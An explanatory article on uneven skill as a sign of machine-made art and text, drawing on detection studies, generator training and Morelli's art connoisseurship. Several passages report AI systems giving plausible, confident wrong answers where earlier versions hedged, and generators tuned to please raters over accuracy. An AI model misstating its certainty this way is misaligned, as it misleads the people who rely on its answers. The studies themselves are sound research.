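# Uneven Skill as a Sign of Machine-Made Work

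## What is an uneven skill profile, and why would it point to a machine?

An uneven skill profile is a mix of strengths and weaknesses in one piece of work that a single person would rarely have. A portrait with masterly lighting and an extra thumb has such a profile, and so does a scholarly article in faultless prose that cites nonexistent books. Generators, the AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video, have often combined expert polish with mistakes that nobody so skilled would make, so many viewers, teachers and editors now treat the combination as a sign that a machine did the work.

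A digital artist who goes by Ilzo gave an unusually exact description of this unevenness. In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked 11,000 people to sort fifty pictures into human work and AI work. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In his post *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, Alexander writes that Ilzo tried an early version and picked out AI pictures he had thought well camouflaged. She objected especially to one of his favourites, "Ancient Gate", a picture of a ruined gateway that Piotr Binkowski had made with an AI generator.

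Ilzo complained that the gate is full of detail that makes no sense. Traces of red and blue paint on bare stone suggest wear, but it is unclear how the gate looked when new. She thought that with all its paint it would resemble a pile of shipping containers. The disks on the left, centre and right seem meant to match, yet they differ in size and colour. The left column has a sort of door under a massive top, while the right column, which one would expect to match it, has two and a half arches that trail off. Human artists who don't know what all the details should be, she said, "get vague". The generator added as much ornament where the design was unclear as it did elsewhere.

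Her criticism concerns the picture's skill profile, meaning the level of skill a work shows in each aspect, such as composition, anatomy, lettering or sourcing. "Ancient Gate" is strong on mood and finish and weak on architecture. Every work has better and worse parts, so a profile counts as uneven only if people rarely produce its high and low points together. An uneven profile is one candidate for a tell, a feature that raises the probability that a machine made the work. Other candidates have little to do with skill. For example, *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) mentions the popular belief that frequent em dashes give away AI writing. The paper's own account of "slop", the usual word for low-quality AI-generated content, is closer to Ilzo's criticism. It describes slop as having "superficial competence", a level of ability that would take real expertise without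 AI, with little substance or craft underneath.

### Uneven compared with what?

A critic who calls a work mismatched may be comparing one part with another, the whole with what its supposed author can do, or the whole with what any human maker does. People easily switch between these comparisons, though each requires different knowledge.

The parts of a work can be compared with each other without any outside information. In "Ominous Ruin", another AI picture from Alexander's test, a reader of Astral Codex Ten noticed that the cliff on the right looks like foreground when it should be background. The reader reasoned that the distortion could have passed for a deliberate effect if both cliffs had it, but with only one cliff wrong it looked like a mistake. The reader also called it a mistake "no human would make", which is a separate claim that the picture alone can't establish.

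Comparing a work with its supposed author requires a record of the author's earlier work. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, reposted a plea from an artist whom strangers had accused of using it. The artist asked people to look up an artist's name and compare the picture with the portfolio before accusing anyone. The record would clear the artist in that case, but in a classroom it can count against a student. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), a study of students learning English, found that compositions containing AI-written passages earned higher complexity scores on automated measures, even though the students themselves might not write at that level. A uniformly excellent essay from a struggling student fails this comparison without being uneven. The mismatch shows only that the student probably had help, which could have come from a sister or a paid ghostwriter.

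Comparing a work with what any human does requires some idea of the whole range of human work. Pueyo, who writes the newsletter Uncharted Territories, uses the term "AI grime" for the irregular variations, ghost edges and pseudo-details that image generators add where a person would leave a clean surface or repeat a texture. He says these marks come from no pencil, brush or drawing program. A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave the example of an imaginary commission for a building with a thousand windows. The generator would draw all thousand in an arrangement that makes no geometric sense, while a human artist would draw two hundred properly and blur the rest.

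Ilzo's criticism contains two of these comparisons. The column that doesn't match its partner is a clash between parts, and the remark about vagueness is a claim about how humans paint. The second matters more, because a clash between parts points to a machine only if human makers seldom produce that clash. The argument therefore depends on how closely human skills go together.

### Why human skills usually rise together

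Marks for student essays directly measure how closely writing skills go together. In *ICLE++*, Li and Ng (2026) had trained annotators score 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English on ten traits, from sticking to the topic to grammar and spelling. They then computed the correlation between every pair of traits, which is 0 when two traits are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.28, between technical quality (grammar, spelling and punctuation) and sticking to the topic, to 0.69. The correlation between vocabulary and technical quality was 0.66. Li and Ng call many of the correlations relatively weak. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2025), in *Exploiting the English Vocabulary Profile for L2 word-level vocabulary assessment with LLMs*, report much stronger correlations, between 0.75 and 0.86, for six aspects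 of 175 learner essays. Part of the difference is probably because their essays covered the whole marking scale, while Li and Ng's clustered in the middle.

These numbers strongly affect how often a person is much better at one skill than another. Suppose that marks on two skills follow bell curves with the same spread, and let *r* be the correlation between them. The gap between a person's two marks then has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √(2(1 − *r*)), in units of the standard deviation of marks on either skill. We can use this to calculate how often someone will score at least two standard deviations higher on, say, vocabulary than on grammar.

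| Correlation between the two skills | Share of people with so large a gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 8% |
| 0.28 | about 5% |
| 0.66 | about 0.8% |
| 0.86 | less than 0.01% |

Real marks don't follow the curve exactly, especially at the extremes, so the last row is only a rough guide. But the same gap can be common or very rare depending on which two skills it separates. Good vocabulary with bad grammar is therefore much more informative than good grammar in an essay that wanders off the topic.

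Psychologists have found the same tendency in mental abilities generally. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, a pattern called the positive manifold. Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* sets out three rival explanations (one general ability, overlapping basic processes, and abilities that help each other grow) and says all three may play a part. There is some direct evidence that abilities help each other grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested 566 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started as better reasoners gained more vocabulary.

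Skills in a craft also tend to develop together because people practise them together. A painter who has mastered light has drawn a great many hands, doorways and faces along the way. One of Alexander's readers applied this to taste, and doubted that a person could learn to paint that well without acquiring some, or would spend weeks on so trivial a subject.

Practice also teaches people to see their own errors. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* gives the example of students factoring quadratic equations. Checking an answer takes the same rules as finding it, so a student who has learned the wrong rules gets the wrong answer and cannot tell. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested this by having 151 students and graduates solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence after each one. The better solvers' ratings separated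 right answers from wrong ones more sharply. They were no better at self-monitoring itself, but they had better information to monitor. The same seems to be true of drawing. *Is artists' perception more veridical?* lists failure to see inaccuracies already on the page as one source of poor drawing, and *The relationship between shape perception accuracy and drawing ability* reports a moderate correlation between drawing realistically and judging shapes correctly. Someone who can paint a convincing child is therefore likely to notice a thumb growing out of its thigh and fix it.

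Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human errors cluster at the edge of what a person knows and tend to come with an admission of ignorance, while large language models, which generate text, made errors across all subjects and stated them with full confidence. This is close to Ilzo's observation, since a painter's vagueness is a kind of "I don't know". However, Schneier and Sanders were describing the models of early 2025, and even then they conceded that some of the oddities had human counterparts.

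Machine skills also tend to improve together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared AI models on eight benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. A model that is better at one thing is usually better at the rest, as is true of students. But a benchmark averages over many tasks, and a high average can hide particular failures. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence beside "holes" of high error, and small changes of wording can be enough to move a system from one to the other. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores systems on ten broad human abilities, put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, but still called the profile of the AI systems of the time "jagged". The case for treating uneven skill as a sign of a machine therefore depends on which strengths occur beside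 which weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on the abilities that AI lacks, similarly argues that the problem with jagged systems is the type of failure as well as the failure itself.

Polished prose was a modest sign of substance in human-written scientific papers, but not in AI-assisted ones. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review, up to June 2024. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among recent papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted ones. Referees' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The researchers inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts, and they do not claim to have shown cause, since authors with weaker results may have relied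 on AI more.

### How much a tell is worth

One can check these impressions with four quantities. The hit rate is the share of machine-made items that a judge (a person, a rule of thumb or a piece of software) correctly calls machine-made. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that the judge wrongly calls machine-made. The chance level is the score expected from blind guessing. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate.

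If a tell appears in 40% of machine-made pictures and 4% of human ones, its likelihood ratio is 10, so finding it multiplies the odds that a machine made the picture by ten. The starting odds depend on the base rate, which is the share of machine-made items among all those being judged. Not finding the tell divides the odds by only 1.6, because 60% of machine-made pictures also lack it. Someone who guesses blindly calls human and machine work machine-made equally often, so their judgement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence.

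A detector's false-positive rate means little without its detection rate, and vice versa. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports a trial of detection software on 100 scientific abstracts, before and after AI models polished the wording. One tool, DetectLLM, flagged 17 of the originals, 17 of the versions polished by ChatGPT and 18 of those polished by DeepSeek, so its likelihood ratio for those two models was about 1. It flagged 25 of the versions polished by Llama, a ratio of about 1.5. Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 2 of the originals, but it also flagged only 1 to 3 of the versions polished by each of the three models. Polished abstracts are a hard case because the content stays human, but a tool that rarely flags anything will have a low false-positive rate on any material.

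A sign of machine-made work is reliable only if it is common in machine work, rare in human work, and likely to stay that way.

How common a feature is in machine work depends on what people choose to show as well as on the generator. Alexander removed submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands before the test began, so two of the best-known signs of machine work at the time were of almost no use in it. Writing varies too, and *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) notes that some AI text doesn't read as slop and some human text does.

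It is hard to show that uneven skill is rare in human work. One of the essays that Li and Ng print, by a student arguing about prisons, received the top mark of 4 for vocabulary and for the clarity of its thesis, 2.5 for development and 2 for persuasiveness. Many readers now take fluent words around a thin argument for a chatbot's work, but the essay comes from a collection that dates from 2009. People have also mistaken old paintings for AI work. A few of Alexander's participants insisted that a lamentation of Christ by Giovanni Girolamo Savoldo, from 1515, must be AI-generated because the anatomy was so bad. In the same test, 60% of participants judged Ingres's *Apotheosis of Homer* of 1827 to be AI. Its Greek lettering looks like gibberish to an English reader, though that may not have been their only reason.

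People who describe tells often doubt that they will last. Pueyo expects AI grime to fade quickly as generators improve. *Cognitive Dark Matter* describes a model that kept failing at a chess task when it could have used software to check its positions, and allows that a new release might fix the example before the article appears. But it traces such failures to missing abilities, including the ability to monitor one's own work, and a gap of that sort could keep producing new mistakes after developers have patched the old ones. A better renderer would remove the tell in Ilzo's gate if the generator merely rendered stonework badly. But if nothing in the process checked whether the two columns belonged to the same building, the next picture may have better stone and columns that still don't belong together.

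## Why do generators produce work that is polished and careless at once?

Developers first train a generator to imitate an enormous amount of human work, then tune it towards whatever people or automatic checks approve. Both stages greatly improve the overall impression a work makes, but they do less for details that have to be exactly right, unless somebody has found a way to check them.

### Imitation first, then approval

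In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, explains how text generators learn. The model receives a passage with the last word missing and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", "deserved" should have a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable.

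A model trained to predict the next word across many web pages and books learns grammar and tone thoroughly, because every sentence contains evidence about them. It learns a particular fact mainly from the passages that bear on it. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who argues that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who denies that language alone can supply that understanding. Even if Sutskever is right, writing fluently requires less of it than writing a correct footnote.

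Most image generators learn by cleaning up damaged pictures. In *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, Goree explains that developers add random speckle, or noise, to real pictures and train a network to recover a sharper version. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, while a second model, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, steers the result towards the user's request. No step in this procedure checks the number of fingers on a hand. The network can learn that hands have five fingers only to the extent that getting this wrong makes its reconstructions worse. A sixth finger affects much less of the picture than the wrong colours do.

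The second stage uses people's judgement. Mitchell writes that companies pay workers to choose the best of several responses and use the choices for further training. Developers of image generators do the same with pictures, and often train a preference model to predict which picture people would choose.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested what people reward when they make such choices. They had 47 people rank sets of four faces and led them to believe that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge only fidelity and quality. In a leaderboard simulated from the rankings, attractive generated faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 points on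 the Elo scale used in chess, which means winning roughly two comparisons in three. More attractive real faces led less attractive generated ones only narrowly, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller in that pairing.

Preference models trained on such choices have similar leanings. Mannering and colleagues compared an attractive but visibly flawed face from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a 2022 generator, with an unattractive face from GPT-Image-2, a far stronger 2026 generator. Four widely used preference models scored the flawed face higher. This is a single example, and the researchers chose the prompts to make the point. Still, tuning a generator on these scores will often reward a pleasing face more than a correct one.

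Tuning a model's manner can even make its content worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers retrained several text models to sound warmer and tested them on factual and medical questions. Error rates, which had ranged from 4% to 35%, rose by about 7 percentage points on average.

Raters and testers also have limited time. The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, points out that most tests of AI reward something visible at a glance, such as a working app or a picture of a chessboard with the pieces in legal positions. People can be impressed by these without following an argument in prose. Accuracy also improves quickly when a program can check it, because developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce whatever leads to an answer that the program accepts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy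 thinks this is why language models improve faster at mathematics and code than at creative work and common sense. So the careless parts of a work tend to be those that a rater wouldn't notice and a program couldn't check.

### What an exact detail requires

Many choices of brushwork, colour or phrasing may satisfy a viewer, but a hand needs five fingers, an inscription has to spell something, a shadow has to fall away from the light, and a citation has to name a work that exists. Each of these depends on something elsewhere, such as the rest of the hand, the position of the sun or the contents of a library, so it isn't enough to know what usually appears side by side. A finger usually has another finger next to it, but a model that relies on this pattern can draw too many. Similarly, a model that has learned what references look like can combine a common surname, a sensible title and a real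 journal into a citation for an article that doesn't exist.

Goree examines a picture of an armadillo from the image generator Midjourney that is both polished and careless. The composition follows advice given to beginning photographers. The ground and sky divide the picture almost exactly into thirds, the animal stands in the centre, and the colours are muted yellows and blues. But the animal is lit from behind while the background seems lit from every side, and the landscape resembles southern Utah, where no armadillos live. Goree suggests that generators reproduce the world as people depict it, and people often draw armadillos in deserts.

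Small errors also add up across a picture. Suppose a picture contains 100 details and the generator gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 99.9% reliability it is about 90%. The average patch looks excellent in both cases, and that largely determines the first impression. A critic like Ilzo needs to find only one patch that makes no sense. The same arithmetic applies to human artists, but the vagueness she described protects them, since a blurred column can't be inconsistent with its partner.

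Language models similarly handle formatting more reliably than exact quantities. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success across a set of closely related instructions. Scores for simple formatting requests, such as adding a postscript, dropped little under the stricter measure. For requests about the number of words, the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%, while GPT-5, a stronger model, still fell from 96% to 88%.

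The same system can also be careful on one attempt and careless on the next. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for marking and assessment, running each model three times. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed the task entirely on another run. Human examiners are inconsistent too, but one who had just marked a set of papers perfectly would seldom fail to mark the next set at all.

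### Why the results can also be too regular

Polished work can also be too typical. Goree attributes the sleekness of generated pictures partly to how the network removes noise, since it can treat small imperfections in a texture as noise and smooth them away. The mathematics partly supports this. Developers commonly score a reconstruction by its squared distance from the original, and the guess that minimizes this error is the average of all the originals that might lie under the noise. A mole that could be anywhere on a cheek disappears in that average.

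This can't be the whole explanation, because the program repeats the cleaning step many times, and a perfectly trained network would put moles back about as often as they occur in real photographs. Real networks are imperfect, and developers also push them towards a narrower range of pictures. According to Goree, steering by caption excludes pictures that don't obviously look like the caption, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on pictures selected for high ratings of visual appeal.

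Pooling people's tastes narrows the range further. Breunig (2025), in *The Rise of Opinionated Models*, quotes the makers of an image model called Krea, who distinguish goals with a right answer, such as lettering and anatomy, from matters of taste. More data and greater variety help with the first, but a model tuned on the choices of both someone who loves fashion photography and someone who loves minimalist drawings will please neither. A summary of Krea's findings by leo1oel (2025), in *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*, says that mixing tastes produces simple symmetric compositions, softened textures and flattened colour. *Position* (2025), a paper critical of the practice, describes the target as an imaginary person with the average preferences of all humanity. Krea's makers had a model to promote, but they were criticising a fault in their own field's products.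 Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement by the company that developed the model with them, also acknowledges an oversaturated "AI look".

The clearest measurements concern faces. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, gave 27 image generators simple prompts that never mentioned looks. They had 550 American adults rate some of the faces, mixed with photographs of real people, for attractiveness from 1 to 7. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored above the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. The gap appeared to shrink with newer releases in automated measures, but not in the human ratings. Between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, the gap fell by more than half in the automated measures but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in the human ratings.

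Attractiveness is only a rough stand-in for typicality or symmetry, which Alvero and colleagues did not measure directly. Still, if a generator gives nearly everyone a good-looking face, its faces vary less than those in an ordinary crowd. Mannering and colleagues found a likely cause in the preference models. When they altered 40 facial features one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest link with the preference score in four of the five models. Tuning generators on these scores shifted faces towards younger and more feminine ones, and sometimes overrode a prompt that asked for an unattractive face.

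Excessive regularity in a generated face is harder to spot than a mistake because no single part is wrong, and researchers have tried training people to notice it. The regularity also makes uneven skill more obvious, since one misplaced earring stands out more in a portrait that otherwise looks better than life.

### Do machines fail where people fail?

If machines failed on the same things that people find hard, their mistakes would look like those of a beginner or a tired expert. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested this on 32 language models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families.

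The researchers used five kinds of task, including additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, and science questions that ranged from elementary to graduate level. They surveyed people to estimate how likely the average person was to fail each item, and phrased every question in 15 natural ways. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, wrong and avoidant, with the last group covering refusals, changes of subject and other non-answers.

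The models were generally less accurate on items that people expected to be harder, but they made errors even on the easiest ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. A person who can add 50-digit numbers can usually add 3913 and 92, but the researchers give that sum as the kind a capable model might still get wrong.

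The study also measured how often models avoided answering, which is close to the vagueness that Ilzo missed in "Ancient Gate". The earliest models often failed to give any usable answer. As developers enlarged them and tuned them with human feedback, avoidance shrank and almost vanished in GPT-4, and plausible wrong answers took much of its place. Zhou and colleagues note that tuning had usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain. A generator similarly replaces vagueness with false confidence when it fills every uncertain part of a façade with ornament. People asked to check the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, and their checking was reasonably safe only on easy additions and many of the anagrams.

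These results are out of date. The newest model in the study is from 2023, and the researchers excluded systems that reason at length or use outside tools. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested newer systems and had better data on human performance. They used 339 mathematics problems from the Korean college entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. When allowed to reason at length, GPT-5.1 solved 93% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 99%.

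The relation between models' errors and human difficulty had also changed. Park and colleagues measured how much a model's error rate rose for each point by which the students' error rate rose, so a value of 1 means the two rise in step. Reasoning raised the value from 0.44 to 0.88 for a weak model, Qwen3-VL-2B, which made its failures more like those of students. With reasoning on, the strongest models had values below 0.4. These low values are partly arithmetic, since a model that misses few problems can't miss many more of the hard ones. But reasoning also led some models to miss problems that students found fairly easy and that the same models had solved without it. This happened on 11 of 204 such problems for Qwen3-VL-32B and on 4 for GPT-OSS-120B.

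Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for a pattern of excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. In one of her examples, Apple researchers added irrelevant remarks to school word problems, and scores fell sharply. One remark, in a problem about picking kiwis, was that five of the fruit were smaller than average.

A later test weakens that example. GPT-4o's accuracy originally fell from 95% to 63%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found a similar drop with newly written remarks, but then removed every remark that a sensible reader might take into account. On the 117 of 945 questions that remained, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 points, even for GPT-4o. The comparison isn't exact because Apple hadn't released its own questions. But many of the failures that looked inhuman were probably reasonable readings of badly posed questions, since people also tend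 to assume that a number in a word problem is there for a reason.

### The reply that people are uneven too

Some apparently strange machine behaviour has close human parallels. Schneier and Sanders, who otherwise stress the differences, note that small changes in wording alter people's answers to opinion polls as well as chatbots' replies. They also compare language models' tendency to fall back on common words with people's habit of relying on whatever comes to mind first. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports the point about wording. Models classified texts using 64 prompts, and their labels often varied most on the texts that three human annotators had disagreed about.

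Models that reason before answering also tend to fail more often where people do. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gave people and models 160 problems about finding the best explanation. People got 82.5% of the problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved, but only 47.8% of those it missed. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared programmers and models on deliberately confusing code. Reasoning models had trouble with some of the same programs as people, though the correlations were modest, at about 0.24 to 0.30. Models without reasoning training showed no such correlation.

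Models' errors are no longer random in every subject, if they ever were. Schneier and Sanders saw errors scattered across all subjects, and wrote that a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. But in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, nearly all answers were correct, and the errors were concentrated in reasoning about probabilities and in questions on which the science was still changing. Different models even gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, perhaps because they had learned from the same texts.

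Unevenness alone is therefore weaker evidence of machine authorship than the early examples suggested. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* mentions a school-level question that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets wrong, and adds that people get it wrong too. Mistakes that would embarrass any competent person are better evidence, and there is some reason to expect a few to remain in generated work. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models predict which exam questions students would find hard. The predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results, and GPT-5's correlation with those results was 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. A generator that can't reliably tell which mistakes look elementary to people may leave those in as readily as any others.

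## What does the detection of art forgeries teach about small details?

Art historians were arguing about telling details long before anyone counted the fingers in generated pictures. Connoisseurship is the attribution of artworks to their makers by trained examination of style and execution, and some of its practitioners came to trust small details such as earlobes over a work's overall effect. Their record is relevant to uneven skill because a forger, like a generator, reproduces the look of a work without knowing everything its original maker knew.

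### Morelli's ears and thumbs

Giovanni Morelli (1816–1891) trained as a doctor in Munich, never practised, and became an Italian senator. He began to publish on paintings in 1874 under the name of an invented Russian, Ivan Lermolieff. At the time, experts attributed pictures mainly by documents or general impression. Morelli thought that relying on general impressions left art history in permanent doubt. He also argued in *Italian Masters in German Galleries* (English edition, 1883) that restorers had repainted or skinned so many old pictures that the painter's touch was often gone from the surface. He considered the shapes the painter had given to the human figure a safer guide.

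The method starts with works whose painter is known from a signature or a document. The connoisseur studies how that painter draws minor details, such as ears, fingernails and hands, and looks for recurring forms. Morelli called such a form a *Grundform*, or ground form, and printed small line drawings of examples. The connoisseur then looks for the same forms in pictures of doubtful authorship.

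Morelli's best-known example is Titian's thumb. Langmead, Nygren and colleagues (2021), in *Leonardo, Morelli, and the Computational Mirror*, retell the scene in which he introduced it. Lermolieff and an Italian guide stand before Titian's portrait of Bishop Ludovico Beccadelli, signed and dated 1552. The guide points to the round ear and to the ball of the thumb, the fleshy pad at its base, which is "too strongly developed". He says the same thumb occurs in many of Titian's other paintings and drawings. The round ear is typical of Titian's early work and most of his middle period.

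The thumb is a small anatomical error in a painter's otherwise superb work. Morelli took it as evidence of a particular human painter because that painter repeated it.

Carlo Ginzburg's essay *Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes* (1980, translated by Anna Davin) explains why Morelli relied on small details. A copyist takes most care over the features everybody admires in a master, such as the raised eyes of Perugino's central figures or the smile of Leonardo's women, so those features are poor evidence of who made a painting. Few people look closely at a fingernail, so the copyist draws it in his own way, and the master drew it from habit too. Morelli wrote that painters repeat such details almost unconsciously.

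Ginzburg compares Morelli's method with those of Sherlock Holmes and Sigmund Freud. In "The Cardboard Box", a story from 1892, an elderly woman receives two severed ears in the post. Holmes notices that one has the same shape as her own and infers that the victim is a close blood relation. Freud wrote in 1914 that Morelli's method was closely related to psychoanalysis, which also works out hidden things from details that others ignore. Morelli, Freud and Holmes's creator Arthur Conan Doyle had all studied medicine, and Ginzburg takes medical diagnosis as their common model. A doctor infers an unseen illness from its symptoms. Such reasoning gives a probable answer about a single case, and nobody can rerun the case to check it.

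### How well has the method worked?

Morelli reattributed hundreds of works, 46 of them in one Dresden gallery, according to History Today's *The Birth of Giovanni Morelli*. His biographer Jaynie Anderson has argued that more than 80% of his attributions still stand. That figure measures agreement with later scholars, many of whom learned from Morelli. Supporters of his rival, Giovanni Battista Cavalcaselle, have claimed that an even larger share of Cavalcaselle's attributions lasted. Both claims are hard to check because most of the pictures have no independent record of who painted them.

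Morelli also didn't always use his own method. His most famous attribution is the *Sleeping Venus* in Dresden, which the gallery had catalogued as Sassoferrato's copy of a lost Titian. Morelli attributed it to Giorgione. Uglow (2011), in *The "New" Giorgione*, shows that he argued mainly from provenance, the record of a work's past owners. A sixteenth-century Venetian, Marcantonio Michiel, had noted a painting of a nude Venus asleep in a landscape in the Marcello family's collection. Morelli's 1880 edition had a footnote on the characteristic details, but he cut it in 1891. He did argue from details when he attributed a *Nymph and Satyr* to Giorgione, citing the forehead, the hair, the eyes and the hand. Scholars now accept that picture as an early work by Dosso Dossi. Two pictures can't establish an error rate, but Morelli's greatest success is poor evidence for his method.

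The method also depends heavily on the reference set. In *Connoisseurship*, a philosopher's account of attribution, Brown (2008) points out that we couldn't know that similar style means the same maker unless we knew who made some of the works by other means. A connoisseur can add works to that core, but each false addition makes the next easier. Morelli ran this risk with Giorgione. He named only three undoubtedly authentic works, but Uglow notes that Morelli took the painter's characteristic details from two other panels in the Uffizi.

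Signatures are less reliable than one might expect. A portrait in Florence bears Giovanni Bellini's name, but Morelli attributed it to Niccolò Rondinello because of its cotton-like clouds. He explained that Rondinello often signed his own pictures with his master's name.

Even a reliable detail usually identifies a painter only among a few candidates. Brown makes this point about the ears Filippo Lippi painted. Other painters may have drawn similar ones, but the detail is useful once the rest of the picture has narrowed the choice to one school and period. The likelihood ratio is then high because such ears are common in Lippi's work and rare in that of his nearest rivals, and their frequency elsewhere hardly matters. Brown adds that a painter who usually draws one kind of ear may sometimes draw another, so the absence of his usual kind of ear is weak evidence against him.

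Painted pottery has allowed larger tests. In the twentieth century John Beazley sorted a vast number of Athenian vases, most of them unsigned, among hundreds of painters. He invented names such as "the Berlin Painter" for the many whose real names are unknown. He compared whole combinations of eyes, hands, ankles and folds of cloth. A 1965 review of his *Attic Red-figure Vase-painters* says that such forms change with a painter's development and speed of work, but recur through much of one painter's work and "rarely, as a system, in another's". On this view, a dozen matching habits may be good evidence that two vases share a painter, even though one matching ear proves little.

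Adrian Ryan, a computer scientist who returned to university to study Classics, tried to teach Beazley's skill to a machine in a 2009 doctoral thesis. Langmead and colleagues report that Beazley's archive, though enormous by the standards of the humanities, was too small for Ryan's learning algorithms. Ryan drew extra mouths, knees and ears himself in the manner of the ancient painters and added them to the training data. He argued that these drawings improved the system because they captured a trained eye's intuition. Langmead and colleagues reply that the system then relied on Ryan's judgement, and they seem to be right. A program that learns partly from an expert's imitations can show that the expert's idea of a style is consistent, but not that it is correct.

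A later study, *I was painted by* (Kipke, Brinkmeyer and colleagues, 2025), used real vase paintings instead of invented drawings to train a neural network to tell five Athenian vase painters apart. It tested the network on whole pictures, on single figures cut out of them, and on sets of details such as an arm, a hand and an eye. Figures from the same vase never appeared in both the training set and the test set, so the network could not succeed by recognising the vase.

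| What the network saw | Share it attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 67.9% |
| Set of details | 67.7% |
| Single figure | 50.5% |

Random guessing among five painters would be right about 20% of the time, so the details do contain information about the painter, as Morelli believed. But the network did equally well with whole pictures, which fits poorly with his contempt for the general impression. Whole pictures did well partly because they also show the composition, subject and shape of the vessel, and some painters had favourites. The network recognised the Berlin Painter in 87% of whole pictures but in only 74% of the sets of details. It recognised Makron, who mostly painted cups, more often from details (79%) than from whole pictures (74%).

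In the tests on details, the network attributed to Makron 79% of the figures labelled as his and 14% of those labelled as Douris's. An attribution to Makron therefore has a likelihood ratio of a little under 6, meaning that it multiplies the odds of Makron over Douris by that amount. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than a fingerprint. Many of the labels come from Beazley and other scholars, so the scores partly measure agreement with connoisseurs. Kipke and colleagues call signatures the only factual evidence that nobody disputes.

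Langmead and colleagues had less success with Renaissance paintings. They used face-recognition software to extract 3,205 faces from 1,866 Kress Collection images. They then cropped the mouths and eyes, reduced each one to a short list of numbers describing its edges, and had a program group similar ones. The groups didn't correspond to artists, and nobody on the team saw much visual similarity within them. The study wasn't a fair test of Morelli's method, and they didn't intend it as one. They never tested the thumbs because the software was better at finding faces than hands, and the numbers may not have captured what a connoisseur sees in a mouth.

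Their most interesting finding was that Morelli's own drawing of Titian's thumb matches neither hand in the Beccadelli portrait. It looks more like hands that Titian painted in the 1540s, such as the one in his portrait of Vincenzo Cappello. Morelli had drawn a typical Titian hand from long experience, and two careful people could arrive at different typical hands from the same pictures. Morelli himself warned that the eye needs very long practice, which makes the method hard to pass on as a checklist.

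### One painting, several hands

When a picture may have more than one maker, experts can disagree about whom to credit, as they do with the *Salvator Mundi*. Christie's sold this painting of Christ as a Leonardo in November 2017 for $450.3 million, then a record for any artwork at auction. Langmead and colleagues describe three opinions. Martin Kemp of Oxford supports the attribution to Leonardo. Carmen Bambach of the Metropolitan Museum attributes the painting to Leonardo's assistant Giovanni Antonio Boltraffio. Luke Syson, who had included it in a Leonardo exhibition at London's National Gallery, believes that Leonardo painted parts of it and assistants painted much of the rest.

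Scholars reasonably attribute only ten to twenty surviving paintings to Leonardo. Accepting this painting would enlarge that reference set by 5 to 10% and change the standard for judging the next candidate.

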